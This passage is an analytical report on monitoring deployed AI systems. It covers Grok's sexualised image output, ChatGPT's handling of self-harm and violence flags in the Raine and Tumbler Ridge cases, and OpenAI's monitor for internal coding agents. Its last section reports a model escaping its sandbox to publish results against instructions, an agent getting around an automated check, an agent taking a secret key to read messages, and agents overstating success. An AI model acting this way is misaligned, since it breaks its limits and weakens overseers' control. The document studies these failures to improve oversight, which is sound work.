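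Simple random checks would have been enough to notice the problem. If 65% of Grok's images were sexualised, as one estimate below suggests, a random sample of 20 would have included about 13 sexualised images. If 0.5% were sexualised images of children, a random sample of 600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

The public record does not show what xAI monitored internally, whether staff sampled Grok's images, whether any alert went off, or when the company first knew of the problem. xAI may have seen it immediately and reacted slowly, or learned of it from the public. Ofcom has used its legal powers to collect evidence from X but has not published it.

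In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) describes monitoring in more detail and says it may re-evaluate a model after a serious incident. Its four main risk areas are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI may add others, but six months after the episode the list did not include intimate imagery. The section on acceptable risk refers to tiers and safety margins but gives no figures.

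### How outsiders counted the images

Two organisations and a newspaper independently measured the scale of Grok's sexualised image generation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, scaled up the results from a random sample of Grok's images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its estimate. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a deliberately cautious estimate for women only. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* summarises the findings of the research group AI Forensics, which studied an earlier period.

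| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 20,000 random images from 11 days | Sample of images from nine days | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January |
| Method | AI-assisted labelling | Review with a conservative count | Google's Gemini model judged ages |
| Scaled up to | 4.6 million images | 4.4 million images | Not scaled up |
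| Result | 3.0 million sexualised, about 23,000 of them showing children | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |
| Main weakness | Did not assess consent | Leaves out men and children | Posts mentioning Grok may not represent all its images |

The first two estimates both support a figure of at least 1.8 million images of women. The Center's total is higher largely because it also counts men. heise online's *Analyses* notes that the Center explained its method in more detail, which makes its figure easier to check.

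Random sampling adds little error to the Center's total. With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on 65% is under one percentage point, or about 30,000 images in the total. Labelling mistakes could matter much more, especially for the estimate of sexualised images of children. That estimate, 23,000, rests on about 100 images in the sample, each representing 230 on X. If the labelling wrongly counted 1 in every 1,000 other images as a sexualised image of a child, about 20 of the 100 would be mistakes and the true figure would be nearer 18,000. Any such images that the labelling missed would raise the true figure.

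Judging age from a picture is also difficult. Of the scantily dressed people AI Forensics found, 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center estimates that children make up about 0.8% of the sexualised images. The gap may come partly from AI Forensics including 18-year-olds, who are adults, and partly from the different samples. The choice of method changes the result by more than sampling error does.

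These figures count images, not victims or crimes. The Center's total includes any images that adults made of themselves, and one person may appear in many images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and nobody has legally assessed every image. The conclusion that Grok made sexualised images on a huge scale still holds, because even the cautious count of images of women exceeds a million.

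### Why private use would escape the count

Outsiders could measure the problem because Grok posted its images publicly. They could sample the images to estimate what percentage were sexualised, and they had an estimate of the total Grok had posted, which let them turn that percentage into a number of images.

When someone makes the same image in the Grok app and does not share it, outsiders cannot see it or count how many such images exist. The person in the photograph may never find out either. xAI similarly observed in its August framework that outsiders can report less about private use than about activity on a social network.

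Researchers can still send the app test requests and see whether it refuses. Such tests can prove that a safeguard fails, but they can't measure how many users exploit the failure. The published estimates therefore cover only Grok's posts on X, and the total for Grok must be higher if people also used the app to make sexualised images. A fall in public posts after 14 January wouldn't prove that the restrictions had worked, because users might have moved to the app.

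### The dispute over responsibility

In early January, X issued a warning that placed the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*, the company said it removes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity, acts against the accounts involved and, where necessary, reports people who seek such material to the police. Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship.

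Only a safeguard in Grok itself could have prevented harm at the pace these images were produced, and X's later restrictions suggest that one was feasible. Engadget puts the rate at 190 sexualised images a minute, which was too many to review case by case. At ten seconds per image, X would have needed 32 reviewers working at any given time. Users did ask for the images, and those who broke the law deserve punishment, but that comes after Grok has made and posted the picture.

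Critics also attacked the first restriction. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called it an insult that Grok would still make such images for anyone "willing to pay for it". Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but it did not protect anyone whose photograph a paying user chose.

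The investigations have not settled whether X broke the law. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures but continued its inquiry. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding against X. Ofcom had discovered that some unverified accounts could reach pornography meant for adults. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to Grok, and Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

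One of those duties resembles a pre-deployment check. UK law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. If X added the image editor without updating its assessment, Ofcom could find a breach without deciding what number of harmful images is unacceptable.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle treats the case as undecided in December 2026. She reports that X's three risk reports never assessed Grok and rated child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If she is right, X's risk assessments had the same gap as xAI's framework.

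### The EU ban on intimate imagery

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models had also let providers choose whether to assess the risk of intimate images, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains. The Digital Omnibus ended that discretion with a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes this wording and a separate clause on child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell an AI system built to make such content, or one without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’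 apps* (2026). The ban also applies to those who use a system to make such content.

This criterion is clear for an app that advertises undressing people, and a regulator can check it by reading the advertisement. A general tool such as Grok is harder to judge because the regulator must decide whether its safeguards are good enough. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A company can show that it has installed both, but the examples don't specify how often the safeguards are allowed to fail.

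Suppose a provider's tool refuses all 3,000 test requests to undress consenting volunteers in photographs. As with the medicine chatbot, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If users made 270,000 attempts a day, roughly the daily number of sexualised images in the Center's estimate, up to 270 a day might succeed. The provider could set a limit, test against it and sample the tool's output after release, but it could not determine from the ban whether 270 a day is acceptable.

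Consent is a second difficulty, because a monitor can't tell from a request or a picture whether the person agreed. A provider can avoid the question by blocking all nude images of identifiable people. A monitor then only has to look for such images, but adults can no longer make them of themselves. X's January rule against putting real people into revealing clothes works this way and is easier to monitor than the legal test. Consent is irrelevant for children, but any test the model failed would itself produce illegal material, so a provider can't simply run thousands of trials.

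The ban also covers a narrower range of images than the outside counts do. A picture of someone in a bikini may be humiliating, and the counts of sexualised or scantily dressed people could include it, but on a plain reading it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Nobody can therefore tell from the 3 million figure how many of Grok's images the ban would have covered. Draft guidelines from the Commission, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may clarify such cases.

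National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they exclude undressing apps from their services. These companies are easier to supervise than the small, often offshore sites that host most of the material.

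Shultz, Heumann and colleagues examined that part of the problem in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) by searching 200 such sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Most of the others were named on pages that linked to undressing tools or in leftover search results. The researchers want the ban to cover pages that link to these tools and the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

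## ChatGPT conversations flagged for self-harm and violence

ChatGPT conversations are private, unlike the images Grok posted on X, so OpenAI may be the only one who can notice when a user writes about suicide or attacking someone. In two cases that ended in deaths, OpenAI's automated systems reportedly flagged the conversations beforehand. In the first, a teenager's family alleges that OpenAI did nothing about the flags. In the second, OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and banned it, but didn't tell the police.

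### From flag to response

According to OpenAI's blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company's response to conversations flagged for self-harm or violence depended at the time on who was in danger.

If a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, the system sent the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to the police.

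OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond with empathy, withhold self-harm instructions and recommend a crisis line when users seemed likely to harm themselves. Classifiers blocked some answers that broke these rules, but OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. Citing privacy, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. It also described no human review of these cases, although conversations flagged for violence could reach a person.

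### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 and later amended their complaint. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory also contained Adam's age, according to the complaint. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although they routinely block requests for copyrighted text.

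If these figures are right, a rule that responded only to single messages scoring above 90% would have been triggered 23 times. A rule based on the number of flags per week could have been triggered by the increase well before April. It also wouldn't have depended on the last image Adam sent, on the morning of his death, which the complaint says scored 0% for self-harm risk.

The lawyers present the scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected in real time, but in their account of the flags they don't explain how they obtained the scores. The family found the conversations on Adam's devices, and OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so someone could have calculated the scores afterwards. In that case, OpenAI had a tool that could have flagged the conversations, but there may have been no flags at the time for anyone to ignore.

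The family also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules before Adam's death. The complaint states that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that the family now accuses the company of intentional misconduct, a more serious charge than the "reckless indifference" in the original complaint.

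In November 2025, OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about suicide, that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts dating back to age 11, and that the complaint quoted selectively from his conversations (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The public can't check that last claim because the full logs are under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

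The 100 referrals are relevant to what caused Adam's death, but they don't help OpenAI's case on monitoring. If ChatGPT recommended help that often, it had detected signs of danger many times, and OpenAI had no rule for involving a person after repeated signs. The terms of service don't make up for this, because people in crisis will predictably break them.

The case has moved slowly. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined it with similar lawsuits, 13 in all according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the case, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps organise the litigation but do not decide whether the allegations are true. The number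 of lawsuits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

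In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers checked whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

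OpenAI staff apparently disagreed about the decision. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police after the user had described violent scenarios over several days. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that some employees wanted to call, but the company's leadership decided against it. Edelson PC is not a neutral source because it is suing OpenAI in the Raine case, but CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

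| Stage | Raine, as the family alleges | Tumbler Ridge, by OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated flag | 377 messages | Yes |
| Human review | None | Yes |
| Response to the user | Conversations continued | Ban in June 2025 |
| Warning to family or police | None | None before the shooting |

The ban enforced OpenAI's rules, but it did little to reduce the danger she might pose to others. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor her through that account. After police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting repeat offenders had missed.

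Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, and officers who visited her in June might have found no grounds to act. Still, the police could have combined OpenAI's information with anything else they knew about her. OpenAI had only the conversations, which made it hard to judge how credible the threat was.

OpenAI has since made its criteria for referral more flexible. It may now consider a user an imminent risk of violence even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

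Work on the new criteria had begun several months before the letter. When a company lowers its escalation threshold, some people it previously decided not to report will meet the new one. In the letter, O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned while the higher threshold was in place. Such a review might have identified the Tumbler Ridge account before the attack, depending on when the new criteria took effect.

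The company also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, refer users to local crisis services, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. The letter gives no deadlines or figures for these improvements.

The Canadian government first responded with political pressure. It summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and ministers later called the meeting disappointing, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Solomon's office later said it was reviewing the letter. By then the government had obtained voluntary promises from OpenAI but had not imposed a legal duty to report threats.

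### How many users show signs of crisis

Any threshold has to work for a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of them show signs of crisis.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
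| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

To make these estimates, OpenAI defined each kind of conversation in detail, had mental health experts review the definitions, and measured how often real conversations matched them. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit indicators, but the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

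The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement could change the results substantially. If its method wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users, 400,000 of these would be false alarms, leaving 800,000 real cases. If it also missed half the real cases, the true number would be 1.6 million. Because real cases are rare, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of them, as with the medicine chatbot's monitor.

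In one of its arguments, the Raine family's complaint cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, as estimated, a classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly. Recall and the false-alarm rate would be far more informative than accuracy.

Human review of every case would be expensive but possible. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1.2 million users would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the most serious 2% would take 100 reviewers, but OpenAI would have to rely on the classifier to rank the cases correctly. The image that allegedly scored 0% suggests how badly that ranking can fail.

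### Where to set the threshold

A simple calculation shows what the choice of threshold depends on. Suppose that a report does an amount of good *B* if the emergency is real and an amount of harm *C* if it isn't. If the probability of a real emergency is *p*, reporting does more good than harm on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If a police visit in a real emergency does 19 times as much good as a needless visit does harm, OpenAI should call the police when *p* exceeds 5%. A mistaken message to a parent may do less harm. If the ratio of good to harm for a message is 99 to 1, the threshold falls to 1%. Showing a crisis line does almost no harm, so ChatGPT can do it on very weak evidence.

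A developer therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI named only bans and police referrals as responses to threats against others. Without an intermediate option, reviewers who were worried but unsure would tend to choose a ban, as they did in June.

No one can measure *B* and *C* precisely, and much of the public disagreement is about how large they are. Families who have lost a child give great weight to the missed emergency. Charbel and Soha Habib, a Lebanese couple, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the death of their 15-year-old son, Mathias. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died. Soha Habib said, "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother", according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

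OpenAI gives more weight to false reports. After Tumbler Ridge, it argued that referring users to the police too readily could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because a reputation for calling the police could drive customers away, but false reports do cause real harm. A frightened person may react badly to armed officers, and someone who was writing a crime novel could end up in a police database.

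The privacy objection applies even if every report is handled kindly, because OpenAI has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few people in danger, and its staff have to read some of the most intimate ones. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted by eWeek, doubts that AI can recognise psychological distress and respond to it appropriately, but she also says that human moderation would raise privacy concerns.

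Reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. For example, if 1,000 people in danger confide in ChatGPT and monitoring gets help to 60% of them, 600 people are helped. Suppose OpenAI then lowers its threshold for reporting, which raises the share to 75%, but fear of a police visit stops 250 people from confiding. Monitoring now gets help to 75% of the remaining 750, or about 560. Fewer people get help even though the monitor's recall has improved, and the 250 who stay silent no longer see the crisis line.

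OpenAI has since tried to avoid this by letting people choose who gets the warning. Since September 2025, parents who use its parental controls can receive safety notifications about their teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can name a friend or relative. OpenAI may notify this person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Self-harm cases can now reach a human reviewer and someone outside the company, which neither step in the August 2025 post provided for.

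Users agree to the warning beforehand, so it is easier to justify than a surprise visit from the police. But it can only help people who have set it up, and those with nobody to name may be the most isolated. For teenagers, the feature depends on parents knowing how their child uses ChatGPT, and Adam Raine's parents learned how he used it only after his death.

### Testing long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its rules. Tests that score a single reply to a single question can't detect this.

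The Raine complaint connects this weakness to OpenAI's tests before release. It cites the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in a newer test with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI approved GPT-4o almost entirely on the basis of single-prompt tests. The comparison supports their criticism of the old test, but if the new test also used harder requests, the length of the conversations doesn't explain the entire drop.

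Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because each reply is another chance to fail. According to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day towards the end. If half of those were ChatGPT's replies and 1 reply in 1,000 was unsafe, ChatGPT would score 99.9% on a single-prompt test, but Adam would have had a 28% chance of receiving at least one unsafe reply each day.

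Testing at several lengths can help separate the two effects. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, runs each of its 1,300 scenarios as separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. One language model plays a user who puts pressure on the companion, which isn't told what behaviour is being tested. A third model judges whether the conversation contains the harmful behaviour. If 2% of one-turn conversations are unsafe and every turn carries the same independent risk, about 13% of seven-turn conversations should be unsafe. A result of 25% would mean the risk per turn rises as the conversation continues, either because the safeguards weaken or because the simulated user becomes more persuasive. Seven turns is still much shorter than months of daily use.

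In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in its own new tests of long, difficult conversations based on real situations. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard tests for future releases. OpenAI thus used what it learned from real use to change the tests for later models, but it didn't publish a score they must reach.

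Clinicians don't always agree on what a good answer is, which limits how precise such a score can be. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, and those who rated the same answers agreed 71% to 77% of the time. An improvement of a few points could therefore depend on whose judgment the automated grader matches.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) explains that by February 2026 the company was simulating extended conversations about mental health. Three months later, it addressed warning signs spread over separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specialised model now writes short *safety summaries* of earlier signs of serious danger, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. With the new safeguards, safe responses rose by 50% in long conversations about suicide and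 self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. Like the sycophancy figures for GPT-5, these are relative changes, so they don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A false note that someone had considered suicide could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as a warning sign. The summaries also require OpenAI to keep sensitive information about vulnerable people in order to notice patterns that no single conversation reveals.

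On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for tests of this kind. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than a measure of its abilities. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the proposed method, in which one AI model plays the user and adapts to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In one example, the user's questions, such as how to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative, seem harmless separately but together reveal preparations for a romance scam.

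Anthropic also warns against using refusals as the measure of safety. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". This conflicts with the Raine family's argument that OpenAI should have kept its rule of refusing to discuss self-harm. The positions are partly compatible, since a chatbot can keep talking to someone in distress while withholding dangerous information and alerting a person. A good test would score these three behaviors separately.

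Automated judges are another source of error. Anthropic notes that they may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning, so it recommends checking their ratings against those of human experts. Its recommendations describe how to test models but don't establish how often any company's model fails.

Better tests of this kind could have exposed the weakness that OpenAI admitted after Adam's death. They would not have affected the referral decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the monitor worked and the reviewers applied a threshold that OpenAI later changed. OpenAI could test referral decisions by giving its reviewers past cases with known outcomes, mixed with harmless ones, and counting how many they would refer.

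Monitoring after release also has to include enough long conversations, and an ordinary random sample may contain too few. OpenAI could draw a separate sample of long conversations and apply the test's rule, which counts a conversation as a failure if any reply is unsafe. For users who start a new conversation every day, it would have to sample whole accounts.

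## OpenAI's monitoring of agents used by its own staff

OpenAI also monitors how its employees use its models, especially the agents that write and run code inside the company. These agents can delete files or use an employee's passwords, so they can do damage even when the user isn't malicious. OpenAI described this monitoring in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. In July, it disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn a model from its staff because of behaviour its tests had missed.

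### Why internal use counts as deployment

A model can cause harm as soon as people use it for real work, whether or not customers can buy it. Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined can be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly include internal use. It also predicts that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public should care about internal deployment even if every released product is safe, because companies use their best models to build the next ones.

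Release criteria often don't cover internal use because they apply only when a model is released. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards for a model rated High to its release. If staff use such a model for three months before launch, it may edit the company's code and run jobs on its servers before anyone has decided whether it is fit for customers.

The law has similar gaps. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a company can treat everyday internal use as exempt research, and rules written for a single product release don't suit a system that changes continuously. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU law covers internal use at all. OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as external deployment.

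### What the monitor reads and flags

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the monitoring as of September. The monitoring at first covered employees' Codex sessions and many training runs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI extended it to all work in which Astra models use tools, including evaluations.

The monitor is a language model that reads the instructions, the agent's chain of thought, the commands the agent runs and their results. It then assigns any misbehaviour to one of 11 categories, up from six in earlier versions, and gives it a severity from 0 to 4. The categories include deception, reward hacking and searching for credentials. The most urgent alerts page the security team, and staff can stop the agent's work.

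The table shows how often the monitor flagged two models when OpenAI used deployment simulation to replay 54,218 internal Codex tasks.

| Severity | Typical behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Overstating confidence or success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | Actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
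| 4 | Actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan | None | None |

In most of the severity 3 cases from Astra, the agent seems to have gone too far in trying to complete its task. In one, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read workplace messages. OpenAI has seen severity 4 only in false alarms and in artificial tests of the monitor.

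### Why employees' reports don't establish recall

In its March account, OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with problems employees had reported. This is a useful minimum check, since a monitor that missed what employees had already noticed would be inadequate. But a monitor can pass this check and still miss most problems.

Suppose that 200 sessions contain serious misbehaviour. Employees report 20 of them, and the monitor flags those 20 and another 60. The monitor catches every case the employees reported and finds four times as many as they did, but its recall is only 40%.

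Agreement may overstate recall because the employees' reports are not a random sample of all serious cases. An employee is more likely to notice a missing file than a false claim that the agent ran a test, and an employee who got the result they wanted may never learn that the agent broke a rule to produce it. The obvious cases that employees do report are probably also the easiest for the monitor to catch.

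To measure recall, testers need cases whose contents they know independently. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gives an example. METR used software tasks that take people between two minutes and four hours. In some runs, the agent did only its main task, and METR set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of these runs. Testers can then count how many of the other runs the monitor flags at that threshold.

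Holding the false-alarm rate constant makes the comparison fair, because any monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. But a 5% rate would be far too high for daily use. If all of OpenAI's 54,218 tasks had been benign, that rate would have produced about 2,700 false alarms. A company that sets a threshold with fewer false alarms has to measure recall again.

### The long-running model

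OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an unnamed model trained to work independently for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical claim about distances between points. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring.

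Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one internal evaluation, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its work.

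OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Pausing a model can prevent further leaks but can't undo one that has already happened. In this case the model leaked a useful training technique, but the same failure could have exposed confidential data.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When an automated check blocked it, the model found a way around the check. It told the user what it was doing, and its chain of thought contained the same explanation.

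OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught these failures. The company says evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour. For example, a ten-minute test can't show how a model behaves after an hour of failed attempts.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It says limited, monitored use revealed the problems, but not whether the monitor or an employee noticed them first, or how long staff kept using the model after the first incident. thezvi praised the pause and the disclosure but criticised OpenAI for not explaining why its earlier system had caught the misbehaviour only afterwards. An explanation would show whether the old monitor missed the signs or flagged them too late for anyone to intervene.

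### From failures to new tests

OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on failures it had observed. For example, a developer could turn the GitHub incident into an evaluation by recreating the task on an isolated copy of the system, keeping the conflicting instructions, and counting how often the model tries to publish its results. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on evaluations based on incidents, it also behaved more safely in real use.

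The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. It trained the new model to remember them better, and reports that the model then stayed within its instructions for longer.

thezvi doubts that forgetting was the main problem. He thinks the model put finishing the task ahead of its instructions, and that OpenAI resumed using it without removing this tendency. A developer could test the two explanations by repeating the restriction just before the model reaches an obstacle. If the model still tries to get past it, better memory won't solve the problem.

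Tests based on incidents have the advantage that the failures really happened. But a model trained on them may learn to avoid those particular situations without becoming more careful in general. The developer can check for this by reserving some incidents for testing.

### From single actions to whole sessions

OpenAI's earlier controls checked actions one at a time. They blocked forbidden actions and required the user's approval for sensitive ones. But a series of permitted actions can have a forbidden result. For example, reading a customer list, creating a file and sending a message are all routine, but an agent that puts the list in the file and sends it to someone outside the company has leaked private data.

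Judging actions separately also produces too many interruptions in long sessions. If harmless sessions contain 2,000 actions each, and every action has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor will interrupt about 86% of those sessions at least once. Users who are interrupted that often will start approving everything.

The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

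This can stop harm that a later review would only record. But the user wants the task finished and may approve a shortcut that puts other people's data at risk. Alerting someone outside the project, as the Astra system does when it pages the security team, avoids this conflict of interest in the most serious cases.

### The evidence for restoring access

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that reviewers judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

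The replay shows that the new safeguards handled known failures better than the old ones. But OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. Even if they had caught all the misbehaviour in 30 independent cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 10% by the 3/*n* rule. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in each replay, so there may have been fewer useful trials than replays.

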